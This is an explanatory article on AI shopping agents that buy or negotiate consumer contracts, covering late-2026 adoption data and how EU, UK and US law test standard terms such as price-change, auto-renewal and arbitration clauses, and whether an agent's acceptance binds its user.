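# AI agents that negotiate consumer contracts and the risk of exploitative terms

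## Consumer contracts made through an AI agent

A consumer contract is an agreement in which a person buys goods or services from a business for private use, such as a phone plan, a streaming subscription, a hotel booking or an order from a web shop. Until recently, a person almost always clicked the button that concluded such a contract online. Since 2025, AI companies have offered software that can open a browser, look for a product, fill in the form and pay. Such a system is a consumer's agent when it finds, negotiates or accepts a contract on a consumer's behalf, and a seller's agent when it negotiates or sells on behalf of a business.

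A consumer who clicks to buy something also accepts terms that they usually haven't opened. Many of these terms are harmless, but others let the seller raise the price, bind the customer for another year or keep a complaint out of court. An AI agent that buys quickly also accepts these terms quickly. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, regards AI's capacity to bind people to contracts, "often without those users knowing or approving the terms", as fundamental to commerce through AI agents.

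### From search to cancellation

Suppose a person wants online storage for family photos and asks an agent to find a subscription. The agent settles on a plan at $10 a month for one year. Somewhere in the contract are these clauses:

- A change clause: the seller may change the price and the terms by posting the new version on its website.
- A renewal clause: the contract renews automatically for another year unless the customer cancels in time.
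- An arbitration clause: disputes go to arbitration, a private procedure in which an arbitrator decides instead of a court.

The agent starts with a mandate, the instructions and limits the user gives it. For a storage plan, these might be "at least one terabyte, no more than $12 a month". The agent searches for plans through a search engine, a marketplace or the sellers' own sites, and then compares them. Software can easily compare price, storage space and customer ratings because they fit in a table. The table seldom shows whether a plan renews automatically unless the user asked about it.

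The agent should next read the contract's clauses, which are in a terms-of-service document linked near the checkout button. It can open and read the document in seconds, but it can also complete the checkout without doing so.

Most ordinary retail purchases involve no negotiation, but some agents can attempt it. Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, can negotiate for its user as well as fill in forms, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Targets Mass Market Automation With New Muse AI Agent*. It could ask the storage company to lower its price or remove the renewal clause. But many web shops have nobody to negotiate with, so the agent can only accept the contract as it stands or look elsewhere.

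Accepting the terms is the most legally important step in making a contract, and it gets the least attention. How an agent accepts them depends on how it places the order. Forter, which screens online orders for fraud, describes two routes in *Agentic BFCM* (2026), its tracker of agents' orders over Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Some agents use the store's own pages, as a shopper would. Others use a commerce protocol, a shared technical format through which the store makes its checkout available to the agent. In the week of November 23, 2026, 80% of the agents' orders on Forter's network went through store pages, where an agent encounters the same link to the terms and the same "I agree" box as a human customer. Whether ticking the box binds the user depends on attribution, the legal rule that treats an agent's actions as those of the person using it.

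Most of the engineering work has gone into payment. Stripe, whose Link wallet pays for Muse's purchases, lets the agent use the shopper's saved payment method at more than a million businesses. Elsewhere it issues a single-use virtual card limited to the purchase the user approved. That protects the card number but does little to protect the shopper from the contract's terms. If the card declined the storage plan's renewal charge, the plan would still have renewed, and the seller might still claim the year's fee.

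The contract continues after the purchase, so somebody has to remember the cancellation date and notice if the seller posts new terms. *Agentic AI and consumers* (UK Competition and Markets Authority, 2026) describes an agent that would monitor subscriptions, flag the ones its user has stopped using, negotiate offers, switch providers and cancel. It would alert the user before any high-impact or irreversible step. An agent whose task ended at payment would do none of this for the photo plan.

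### Why the terms go unread

All three clauses are standard terms, which a business writes in advance and offers unchanged to all its customers. The practice is much older than the internet. Gilbert + Tobin give the example of a parking machine. The operator sets the conditions beforehand and displays them on a sign, and the driver accepts them by inserting coins. A business with a million customers could hardly negotiate a separate agreement with each one, since for a small purchase like parking, the negotiation would cost more than the purchase itself.

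Hardly anyone reads the terms of online contracts. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the sites of 90 online software companies. Only one or two shoppers in every thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those left too quickly to have read more than a small part. The share who read the agreement was therefore even lower. The study covered only software companies, and its data come from an earlier web.

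Not reading the contract carefully is fairly sensible for an individual shopper. A careful reading of the storage contract might take half an hour, a dispute is unlikely, and the shopper can't change a clause they dislike. But when nobody reads carefully, a seller loses almost no customers by writing a harsher clause and gains almost none by writing a kinder one.

An AI agent spares the consumer the half hour of reading. Accenture's *Consumer Pulse Research 2026* (2026) lists "too much fine print" among the reasons people turn to AI for help with buying. The offer is still take-it-or-leave-it, however, and the agent's fast reading helps only if it knows which clauses its user would want to avoid.

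### Who decides, and who runs the agent

Agents differ in how much they do without asking. An agent that only advises might recommend the photo plan and point out the renewal clause, but the user signs up on the site themselves. According to the Competition and Markets Authority, most consumer AI had worked this way up to March 2026, supporting decisions but leaving people to act on them.

Other agents act only after the user confirms. OpenAI's wallet for agents, announced in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), requires a security check for every purchase. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026), the user reviews the items, the total and the selected card, then approves with a fingerprint or a face scan. The contract is directly between the user and the business. This kind of confirmation is a good check on price but a weak one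 on contract terms, which are not on the list of things to review. A user buying the photo plan would approve the storage, the amount and the card, and would accept the three clauses with the same fingerprint.

An agent that acts alone completes the purchase within its mandate and reports afterwards. OpenAI expects to move some way in this direction, with users eventually delegating purchases within set parameters such as spending limits, categories or time periods, according to the Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026). A user who wanted to rule out arbitration clauses would need a different kind of setting from these.

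One agent can work in all these ways, buying paper towels without being asked but checking with the user before it books a holiday. Much then depends on what its designers count as a serious step. An agent that must ask for confirmation only above $200 could sign up for the photo plan, and accept its clauses, without checking with the user.

Who owns an agent matters as much as how autonomous it is. Muse and ChatGPT are independent of the shops where they buy, while Amazon's shopping assistant and Walmart's Sparky are built into marketplaces. Home Depot's assistant, Magic Apron, belongs to the seller. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that the company extended it to all its stores in August. Magic Apron may give excellent advice about products, but consumers have little reason to expect it to object to Home Depot's terms.

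An agent that is independent of the shop can still have a conflict of interest if its provider earns fees on purchases. Meta offers Muse for free and hopes to cover its running costs with transaction fees from online checkouts, as Landymore reports in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026). Consumers also can't always use the agent they prefer. Amazon blocks outside agents, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026), so a shopper who wants an agent's help on Amazon's site has to rely on Amazon's. The line between independent agents and sellers' own services isn't always clear either. Target's customers can now get product ideas inside ChatGPT and buy the products in a single checkout, so an independent assistant and a seller's shop appear on the same screen.

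### How far people let agents go in late 2026

AI agents can shop for consumers, but they are not yet very good at it. In autumn 2026 the card company Visa told 22 personal agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, and each agent made 15 shopping trips. Wahba reports that only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misread what the shopper wanted or failed to ask an obvious question, such as whether the television had to work with a games console. Unlike these everyday products, a subscription also requires the agent to interpret a contract, and the shopper has to live with the result for a year.

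Most consumers welcome help from an AI agent but want to complete the purchase themselves. Accenture surveyed 25,590 people in 16 countries and found that 74% would let an agent handle routine tasks. Only 32% would let it make the final choice of what to buy, and even then the consumer would still make the payment, according to the retail trade magazine Chain Store Age. Just 9% were open to fully autonomous shopping. Yet 74% also said they would trust a personal agent more than their best friend to make a purchase for them, which mainly shows how much the answers depend on the question.

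Smaller surveys had similar results. The research firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 322 US consumers and found that willingness to let AI make purchase decisions was highest, at 11%, for products such as personal care and household supplies. In Visa's *Business-to-AI Report*, which Chain Store Age summarised, 58% of US consumers were comfortable with an agent comparing prices and 38% with one completing a purchase. Six in ten would not let an agent spend anything without approval.

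People were even more cautious in their actual spending. Agents made fewer than 1% of US purchases over the Black Friday and Cyber Monday weekend of 2026, according to Ndidi Oteh, the head of Accenture's marketing and commerce arm (quoted in Lichtenberg, *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption*, 2026). The payments company Adyen reported that agents made less than 0.5% of the transactions it processed. Accertify, a fraud-prevention firm, looked at a sample of online retailers on Black Friday. More than half of them (55%) had received orders from agents, but these orders came to far less than 1% of all purchases. The share may be smaller still by value. Landymore cites $20 million in agents' orders at Stripe over the weekend, which is about 0.05% of the $40 billion in total payments there a year earlier.

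Agents placed 197 times as many orders on Forter's network as in the 2025 peak season, though the multiple is that large only because they placed so few in 2025. Muse accounted for 53% of agents' orders there in the last full week of November, about two months after Forter first detected it. Agents' orders are also larger, averaging $218 compared with $98 for direct purchases. Their travel orders average $509, and cancellation and refund terms in travel can cost consumers a lot of money. Oteh expects agents to reach about 10% of purchases around Cyber Monday 2027. Her company sells advice to retailers preparing for that outcome, so the forecast calls for some caution, but even a fraction of that share would mean a great many contracts that no human has read.

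### A bad price and a bad clause

A consumer's agent can fail its user on price or on terms, and a defence against one failure does little against the other. If the agent pays $12 a month for the storage plan when $10 was on offer, the user loses $24 over the year. The loss is certain and the total is visible on the approval screen. A budget limit and a second quote will usually catch it. (Price is also where an agent with weaker bargaining skills loses money to a stronger one.)

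The renewal clause costs the user nothing on the day of purchase, but a year later it costs $120 if they no longer need the storage and have forgotten to cancel. If the seller has meanwhile used the change clause to raise the price to $15 a month, the renewal costs $180, and the terms the agent checked at sign-up may no longer be in force. The arbitration clause has no effect until something goes wrong, such as the seller deleting the photos. It then determines where the customer can complain. A spending limit of $12 a month would not stop the agent from accepting these clauses at sign-up. An agent could negotiate the price down to $9, accept all three clauses and leave its user worse off than a less skilled agent that paid full price for a contract without them.

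Protection against a bad clause has to come mostly before acceptance, from reading the contract and from a mandate that lists the terms the agent should refuse. It also takes some judgment, because many people want their photo storage to renew automatically, for example. A clause that one customer dislikes is not necessarily an unfair term, which is one that a legal test treats as too one-sided to enforce.

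A clause detector is a program that labels clauses as probably unfair or probably acceptable. Suppose the storage contract has 60 clauses, a court would strike down the three described above, and a detector flags five clauses, two of them correctly. Precision is the share of flagged clauses that are unfair, here two out of five, or 40%. Recall is the share of unfair clauses that the detector flags, here two out of three, or 67%. The base rate is the share of all clauses in a body of contracts that are unfair, which in this contract is three out of 60, or 5%. Accuracy is a poor guide when the base rate is so low, because a program that labelled every clause acceptable would be right about 57 of the 60 without finding any of the unfair ones.

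## The legal tests for an unfair term

To decide whether a clause is unfair, judges in the EU, the UK and the US consider its wording together with how the seller presented it, what else is in the contract and what the customer would have been entitled to without it. An agent can work through each test step by step. Some steps only require checking a list, but others are hard even for judges.

The agent first has to know which country's law applies, and the law named in the contract may not settle this. Suppose the photo-storage company is in California and its terms specify Californian law. UK fairness rules still apply if the contract has a close connection with the UK, for example because the seller targets UK consumers, according to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) guidance for businesses, *Unfair contract terms* (2026). EU law has a similar safeguard for consumers whose contract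 specifies the law of a non-EU country.

### The EU directive

The EU's test comes from *Council Directive 93/13/EEC on unfair terms in consumer contracts* (1993). A directive is an EU law that each member state has to write into its national law. This one predates online shopping, but it is not about to be repealed. The European Commission's proposal for a *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would repeal a different directive, on unfair commercial practices, and cites a review that found the 1993 directive still relevant and necessary.

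An agent could apply the directive in this order:

1. Check that the seller wrote the clause in advance. The directive covers only terms that the parties did not negotiate individually. A clause counts as not negotiated if the seller drafted it beforehand and the consumer could not influence its content, and a seller who claims otherwise has to prove it. Bargaining over one clause does not remove the protection from the rest of a standard contract.
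2. Set aside any clause that only repeats mandatory law.
3. Set aside the core terms. Under Article 4(2), a court may not review the definition of what the customer is buying, or whether the price is too high for it, as long as these terms are in plain, intelligible language.
4. Check the language of every other written clause. Article 5 requires it to be plain and intelligible. If a clause has two possible meanings, the consumer gets the more favourable one.
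5. Compare the clause with the Annex, a list of 17 kinds of term that may be unfair.
6. Apply the general test in Article 3.

In the storage plan, the $10 price and the amount of storage are core terms. If the company charged $30 for the same plan, a court could not rule the price unfair, however bad the deal. The later steps apply to the change, renewal and arbitration clauses.

The Annex has an entry close to each of the three. However, the blog post *Unfair terms and mortgage enforcement* (2013) reports that the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, has ruled that the list is only indicative and non-exhaustive. A court can therefore find a listed clause fair and an unlisted one unfair.

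The directive also sets only a minimum standard. Member states may protect consumers further but must notify the Commission when they do, according to the European Commission's page *Unfair contract terms directive*. Some countries have turned parts of the Annex into outright bans. An agent that checked terms only against the directive would miss these stricter rules.

### The two questions in Aziz

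Any term that survives the first five steps is assessed under Article 3(1), which the CJEU quotes in *Banif Plus Bank*, a 2013 case about a consumer loan. A term is unfair if it creates "a significant imbalance in the parties' rights and obligations" at the consumer's expense and is contrary to good faith. Both "significant imbalance" and "good faith" are hard to translate into rules that a program can apply.

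The court made both more concrete in *Mohamed Aziz v Caixa d'Estalvis de Catalunya* (2013). Aziz had borrowed €138,000 from a Catalan savings bank, with his home as security, and stopped paying in 2008. His contract set interest on late payments at 18.75% and allowed the bank to demand the whole loan after a missed instalment. A Spanish judge asked the CJEU how to tell whether terms like these were unfair.

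To find an imbalance, a national court should ask which default rule, such as a statutory rate of interest on late payments, would apply if the contract had no such clause. The worse off the clause leaves the consumer compared with that default, the greater the imbalance. The court should also consider what means national law gives the consumer to stop the seller from using unfair terms, according to the CJEU's press summary (2013).

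To decide about good faith, the court asks whether a seller who treats customers fairly would have had good reason to expect this consumer to accept the clause if the two had discussed it individually. According to the directive's preamble, which the CJEU quotes in the judgment, a seller can satisfy good faith by dealing fairly with a customer "whose legitimate interests he has to take into account".

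The storage plan's change clause does badly on both questions. Under ordinary contract law, neither side can change an agreed price alone, so the clause removes most of the value of agreeing on $10 a month for a year. If asked directly, a customer might well accept an annual increase in line with inflation, but would be very unlikely to accept whatever price the company chooses to post on its website.

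A serious enough loss of legal rights can be a significant imbalance by itself, even if little money is at stake. Mondaq's *ECJ clarifies assessment of fairness of consumer contract terms* explains that, in a later ruling, the CJEU told national courts to look beyond how the cost of a clause compares with the value of the contract. An agent that ranked clauses by their expected cost in dollars would be applying the wrong test and would put the arbitration clause near the bottom.

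### The UK Consumer Rights Act

The UK took over the EU test before it left the Union, and section 62 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015 uses almost the same words. English courts still ask the Aziz question about an imagined negotiation. The steps around the general test differ, however:

1. Look for prohibited terms. A seller can never exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, or take away basic statutory rights such as the right to goods that match their description.
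2. Decide whether the clause is a core term. It must set the main subject matter, or the complaint must be about the level of the price. It must also be both transparent and prominent.
3. Compare the clause with the 20 entries in Part 1 of Schedule 2, which the CMA calls the Grey List. A clause that works like one of these can never be exempt as a core term.
4. Apply section 62, taking into account what the seller is supplying, the circumstances when the parties agreed the term, the other terms and any other contract on which it depends.
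5. Check transparency separately, because an obscure written term breaks the law even if it is fair.

The Act omits the directive's first step and covers individually negotiated terms as well as standard ones, so a UK consumer whose agent negotiates a clause keeps a protection that an EU consumer might lose.

A term is prominent if the seller presents it so that an average consumer would notice it. The average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, but the CMA accepts that even such a person often ticks the box without reading the terms. A price in large type beside the order button easily meets this test, while a fee in clause 47 probably does not. Software could find that fee in a second, but this does not obviously make it more prominent to the person paying.

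The exemption is also narrower than its wording suggests. In a case about gym contracts, the High Court treated the minimum membership period and the monthly fee as part of the main subject matter. By analogy, the storage plan's first year at $10 a month is probably core, but the terms on how and when the seller may change that price are not, because the timing, method and variation of payment remain open to review. A fee is also unlikely to be exempt if the customer gets no identifiable service for it.

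Short sentences alone don't make a term transparent. The CMA gives the example of a clause that lets a seller change the price "upon reasonable notice". The clause is easy to read, but consumers can't work out from it how much the price might rise, how often or why.

Under section 62, the imbalance has to be in the particular term, not in the contract as a whole, and good value elsewhere does not necessarily cure it. A term that gives both sides the same right can still be unbalanced if the right is useful mainly to the seller. A court also looks at what a clause allows rather than how the seller has used it so far. An agent can therefore assess the change clause at sign-up without predicting whether the company will ever use it.

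An imbalance makes a term unfair only if it is also contrary to good faith. In *ParkingEye v Beavis* (2015), a driver challenged an £85 charge for overstaying the two free hours in a retail car park. The Supreme Court accepted that the charge went beyond what he would otherwise have owed, but found no breach of good faith. The operator had a legitimate reason to free up spaces, the signs were clear, and the amount was no higher than necessary. A program that looked only for one-sided penalties would have wrongly flagged the clause.

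### The CMA's guidance of 2026

The CMA published its *Draft guidance* on these rules on 22 January 2026. The final version followed on 22 July and immediately replaced the 2015 guidance, though the law had not changed. According to Lewis Silkin's *CMA's new unfair contract terms guidance is here* (2026), the CMA aimed to cut a 245-page document to nearly half its length, and businesses worried that the draft extended their obligations beyond the Act.

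The final text makes it clearer that transparency is a separate legal duty, and adds examples on price increases, cancelled bookings, damage deposits and the choice of courts. The most useful part for agent developers is a long list of clauses that the CMA considers unlikely to be fair, many of them next to a rewritten version that is more likely to be fair. These are the regulator's views and a court could disagree, but Lewis Silkin, a law firm, expects the CMA to use the guidance as its standard for enforcement.

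The rules also cover the contract between a consumer and the provider of their agent. When Meta launched Muse in the UK in November, the CMA (2026) pointed out that consumer law applies to personal AI agents and requires their terms and conditions to be fair. A user's contract with the provider might therefore contain an unfair term before the agent has bought anything.

Sellers have growing reason to avoid terms that fail these tests. The CMA can now fine a business up to 10% of its global turnover or £300,000, whichever is higher, without going to court. By July 2026 it had opened two investigations into unfair terms but had not finished either. EU countries must be able to impose fines of at least 4% of turnover in coordinated cross-border cases, according to the summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Australia went further in November 2023, when it introduced civil penalties for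 using unfair standard terms. The maximum for a company is the greatest of A$50 million, three times the benefit gained, or 30% of turnover during the breach.

### Unconscionability in the United States

The US has no general statute on unfair terms in consumer contracts. Consumers who object to a clause mostly rely on unconscionability, the doctrine that lets a court refuse to enforce a grossly one-sided contract or clause. Section 2-302 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that almost every state has adopted, lets a judge refuse to enforce the contract, remove the clause or limit its effect. The section covers sales of goods, but courts apply the same doctrine to services such as photo storage.

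The best-known case is *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Co.* (1965). Ora Lee Williams had bought household goods on credit from a store in Washington, D.C., over several years. A clause in the contracts spread each payment across everything she had bought, so she owned none of it until she had paid for all of it. She owed $164 when she bought a stereo for $515. After she fell behind, the store tried to take back the earlier purchases as well. The appeals court held that a contract could be unenforceable if one party had no meaningful choice and the terms unreasonably favoured the other. It sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether Williams's contracts met that test.

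Courts divide the test for unconscionability into two parts. Procedural unconscionability concerns how the customer came to agree, and its signs are surprise, pressure and a lack of real choice. Substantive unconscionability concerns how harsh the term is. Most states require some of both, and many use a sliding scale on which a very harsh term needs less evidence of a bad process. An agent would have to collect evidence on both parts and weigh it together.

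This test is harder for a consumer to meet than the European one. In the EU, the seller's use of a standard term is enough to open the clause to review. In the US, a take-it-or-leave-it contract usually shows only a little procedural unconscionability, and the seller can argue that the customer could have gone elsewhere. If an agent compared ten storage plans before choosing this one, the seller might even cite that comparison as evidence.

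The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars, approved a *Restatement of the Law, Consumer Contracts* in 2022. A restatement summarises the rules that courts have developed, and courts often follow it although it doesn't bind them. This one accepts that consumers don't read standard terms. The terms become part of the contract if the consumer signals agreement to the deal after reasonable notice of the terms and a reasonable opportunity to review them. In return, the *Restatement* relies on courts to police the content of the terms through the rules against unconscionable and deceptive terms. Attorneys general from more than 20 states opposed an earlier draft because they thought it weakened the consent requirement too much and gave consumers too little protection in return.

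The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 gives arbitration clauses special protection. They are enforceable unless a defence that applies to contracts in general, such as fraud or unconscionability, defeats them. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), two customers billed $30.22 in sales tax on a "free" phone joined a class action, although their contract required individual arbitration. California's courts regarded most such bans on class actions in consumer contracts as unconscionable, but the US Supreme Court ruled five to four that the federal Act overrode California's rule.

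After the decision, a court can still refuse to enforce an arbitration clause with excessive fees or a biased way of choosing the arbitrator. In *Heckman v. Live Nation* (2024), a federal appeals court rejected Ticketmaster's clause because of the unusual rules for arbitrating large numbers of claims. But a court can no longer reject a clause merely because it rules out class actions, which are often the only affordable way to pursue a claim of $30.

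### The three storage clauses compared

If the storage company used the same contract everywhere, its customers would have quite different rights:

| Clause | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller may change price and terms by posting them online | Probably unfair | Probably unfair | A change without notice may not bind the customer |
| Contract renews for another year unless the customer cancels in time | Depends on the deadline and on national law | Depends on the deadline and reminders, but the full extra year counts against it | Usually valid if the seller disclosed it clearly and the customer consented |
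| Disputes go to arbitration | Probably unfair | Automatically unfair for claims up to £5,000 | Usually enforceable |

The clearest case in Europe is a clause that lets the seller change the contract without a valid reason stated in it. Both the Annex and the Grey List include such terms. The CMA's examples of terms unlikely to be fair include a very similar one, which lets a company change its conditions whenever it "deems necessary". The CMA's rewritten version allows changes only for legal and regulatory reasons, and gives the customer a month's notice and a way to end the contract. For price rises, the CMA suggests one a year, for stated reasons and no higher than inflation.

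A right to cancel would improve the storage company's clause, but the clause might still be unfair. The customer must be able to leave in practice, and the CMA mentions the difficulty of moving digital content to another provider. A customer with ten years of family photos in storage could find it hard to move them.

American courts tend to examine how a company changed its terms rather than the clause itself. In *Douglas v. U.S. District Court* (2007), a telephone company posted new terms on its website, including an arbitration clause, without telling an existing customer. The appeals court held that he was not bound by them because customers have no duty to keep checking a website for new terms. The storage company would be in a much stronger position if it emailed its customers in advance and let them leave.

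The renewal clause is harder to judge because the exact cancellation deadline is not given. The customer has to cancel "in time", and the lists object only to an unreasonably early deadline. A deadline the day before renewal, with a reminder two weeks earlier, would probably be acceptable in many countries. The CMA is more doubtful about a contract that commits the customer to another fixed year when a rolling monthly plan would serve them just as well.

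Specific rules increasingly settle this question without the general test. Since March 2022, German law has allowed a standard service contract to renew only if the customer can then leave at any time with no more than a month's notice. If a German court classed the storage plan as a service, the extra year would be void whatever the deadline. The UK has legislated for reminders and for a 14-day cooling-off period after each renewal covered by its new subscription rules. The government expects those rules to take effect in spring 2027, according to the CMA's guide, *Writing a fair contract for customers*. The first detailed regulations, *The Consumer Subscription Contracts (Cancellation and Information) Regulations 2026*, are in draft.

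In the US, a 2010 federal law requires online sellers to disclose automatic renewal terms clearly, obtain the customer's informed consent and provide a simple way to stop the charges. California also requires a reminder 15 to 45 days before a contract of a year or longer renews. These rules are the most likely to help a user, and an agent that considered only unconscionability would miss them.

The three legal systems differ most on arbitration. UK law makes a compulsory arbitration clause automatically unfair for claims of £5,000 or less, which would include a claim over a $120 subscription. The CMA considers such a clause likely to be unfair for larger claims too. In the EU, the Annex lists terms that hinder legal action, including some that force consumers into arbitration. The first Aziz question also counts against the clause, because the customer could go to court if the contract didn't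 include it. An American customer with the same contract and the same deleted photos would normally have to arbitrate.

### What software can look up and what it has to judge

Some steps are close to a lookup. A program can check whether a clause excludes liability for death or injury, or imposes arbitration on a small UK claim. It can also extract the cancellation deadline, the notice period for a price rise and any right to leave. German law makes a similar distinction for judges between the terms listed in section 309 of the Civil Code, which are void without any weighing of interests, and those in section 308, which the court still has to weigh.

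Many entries in the Annex and the Grey List contain a word that requires judgment. They cover, for example, "unreasonably early" renewal deadlines, contract changes without a "valid" reason, and "disproportionately high" cancellation charges. Software can match the storage plan's renewal clause to the right entry. But to decide whether 60 days is unreasonably early, it needs information about what the customer is buying, whether the seller sends reminders and how easily the customer can cancel.

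The general tests require more. A good legal database could answer much of the first Aziz question because default rules are written down, although the agent would need the rules for every country where it shops. No database contains the hypothetical negotiation in the second question. As practical substitutes, the CMA suggests asking whether a typical customer would be surprised to have the term pointed out, and whether the customer's lawyer would press for its deletion. Both questions come from a case about letting agents. A language model can give a plausible answer to either, but its plausibility is not evidence of how a court would rule.

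Context can also justify a term that would otherwise look unfair. A Scottish court upheld a term that made a customer pay 75% of the price after cancelling. That would look indefensible in an ordinary holiday contract, but this one was for a place in the crew of a round-the-world yacht race. A late withdrawal could leave the organiser short of trained sailors, and a clear table set out how the charge rose over time. One term may also soften another or make it worse, which a program will miss if it reads each clause separately.

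Some unfair terms have little in common with the standard examples. *The not-so-fine print* (Montgomery, 2026) describes cases handled by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. In one, a financial adviser tried to charge a customer £800 for time spent on their complaint. The regulator considered the term unfair because it could deter people from complaining. In another, a travel insurer had worded its rule on 12-hour delays so vaguely that it wrongly refused claims, and it paid out £18,000. A search for arbitration clauses would find neither problem, even though the first also made it harder to get a complaint heard.

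When the CMA consulted on its guidance, somebody suggested marking the example clauses red, amber or green. The CMA refused because readers might take the colours as definitive, when fairness depends on the facts and context (*Unfair contract terms summary of responses to the consultation*, 2026). A consumer's agent that marks a clause red for its user runs the same risk. It would be more accurate for the agent to name the rule or list entry that the clause resembles and any fact it could not establish, such as the last day to cancel the photo plan.

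## When an agent's acceptance binds the consumer

When a consumer's agent ticks "I agree", the contract normally binds the consumer, even if they never saw the terms. American statutes come close to stating this. In the EU and the UK, ordinary contract law probably leads to the same result. But legislators there wrote several consumer protections for human buyers, and it is unclear how well these work when software does the buying.

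### Attribution

Only people and organisations can be parties to a contract. An AI agent owns nothing and can't be sued, so a contract with the agent itself would leave nobody to pay the seller. The word "agent" is misleading because in law an agent is a person who acts for somebody else and can be liable for exceeding their authority. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it.

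In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's website chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after flying. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages.

The same logic applies to a consumer who uses an agent. The main American rules are in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted. Under section 14, two programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. A program and a person can also form a contract. The rest of contract law still governs the effect of the terms, so a court can refuse to enforce an unconscionable clause.

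The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule in section 101(h). A court may not deny effect to a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". E-SIGN does not define when an action is attributable. Under UETA, the seller may prove in any manner that an electronic act was the user's. A login, a saved card and an instruction in the chat history would probably be enough proof.

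A recent American ruling under a different statute also treats the user as the one who acts. In August 2026, a federal appeals court vacated a preliminary injunction that Amazon had won against Comet, a shopping agent from the AI company Perplexity. The law firm William Fry explains in Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) that the court saw the user who directs the agent as the person accessing Amazon's systems. The case was about computer misuse, so it only indirectly supports attributing an agent's actions to its user in contract law.

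The United Nations' trade-law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. Under the model law, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing a system's actions, that procedure applies. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The model law has no force until a country enacts it. In the EU, national contract law mostly governs attribution. The European Law Institute's *Guiding Principles for Automated Decision in the EU* (2022) recommend a similar rule, attributing automated decisions to the operator that chose to use the system.

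### When the agent gets it wrong

Suppose the user asked for one terabyte at no more than $12 a month, and the agent orders ten terabytes at $60. If a human assistant had done this, a court would ask what the user had authorised and what the user had led the seller to believe. Software, however, has no authority of its own to exceed. The order would probably bind the user, because the seller saw a valid account, a saved card and a completed order, and knew nothing about the user's limits.

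Section 10 of UETA lets an individual escape some mistakes in automated transactions, and the seller can't exclude this right in its terms. The conditions are strict, however:

- The individual made the error while dealing with the other side's electronic agent.
- That electronic agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error.
- On learning of the error, the individual promptly told the seller, took reasonable steps to return whatever they had received, and had not benefited from it.

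The section suits a person who types 11 instead of 1 into a form with no review page. It does not fit the storage order well, because the user's own software made the error and most checkouts let the buyer review the order. The user would then have to rely on the general law of mistake, which rarely helps when only one side was mistaken, unless the other side knew or had reason to know of the mistake.

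In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered whose knowledge counts when both sides use software. After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, a trading firm's program sold ether at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed the trades. The majority looked at what the programmer had known and intended when he wrote the program, found no sign that he had set out to exploit a mistake, and upheld the contracts. That approach worked for a program with fixed rules, but it is harder to apply to a language model, whose developers can't foresee most of what it will do in a particular negotiation.

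The UNCITRAL model law deals with surprises more directly. The other party may not rely on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew this or should have known. A storage company that had seen the $12 limit could therefore hardly hold the user to the $60 order. Sellers can't see most mandates, so the rule would help more if agents sent the relevant limits with the order. Disclosing a budget can weaken the agent's bargaining position, but a statement such as "this agent may not accept arbitration" reveals much less.

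### How bargaining can cost the consumer protection

The EU's 1993 directive does not cover individually negotiated terms, so if a consumer's agent really bargains over a clause, the consumer might lose the right to challenge it.

Suppose the user's agent asks a storage company to remove the renewal clause. The company's agent refuses but offers a later cancellation deadline, and after several messages they settle on seven days before renewal. A year later, the user misses the deadline and argues that the clause is unfair. The company replies that the directive no longer applies to the clause because the user influenced it. Treating the agent's bargaining as the user's own helps the company make this argument.

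Article 3(2) leaves the change and arbitration clauses open to review, because the agents bargained only over renewal. For the renewal clause itself, the company has to prove that the consumer was able to "influence the substance of the term". This has been hard to prove when the only evidence was a signature on a printed form, but two AI agents leave a complete written record of their bargaining, which the company could produce in court.

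A record of messages does not prove influence, though. In *Ibercaja Banco* (2020), a Spanish bank had lowered the minimum interest rate on a customer's mortgage from 3.25% to 2.35%. She wrote by hand that she understood the rate would never fall below the new minimum. The CJEU held that this statement did not by itself show that she had been able to influence the clause. The bank had changed many such contracts under a general policy, which suggested that she had not.

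The same reasoning applies to a fixed menu. If the storage company offers a yearly plan at $10 a month or a monthly plan at $12, the agent chooses between two standard contracts and has no influence on either. Germany's Federal Court of Justice has required that customers be free to propose their own wording, with a real chance of getting it accepted, rather than just choose between prepared texts. A seller's agent that writes fluent, personal messages may still be limited to a list of concessions the company approved beforehand. A court would need to see that list, as well as the conversation, to know whether the bargaining was real.

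The hardest cases are between these extremes. If the seller's agent accepts any deadline from one to sixty days, the consumer has influenced the deadline but not whether the contract renews automatically. Courts have not yet settled how Article 3(2) applies to such bargaining between AI agents.

If an agent negotiates new wording for a clause that stays in the contract, the user could gain a slightly better term but lose the right to challenge it. Bargaining over the price carries little of this risk, since a clearly stated price is already largely exempt from fairness review. Asking to delete a clause is also fairly safe, because if the request succeeds, ordinary law applies instead.

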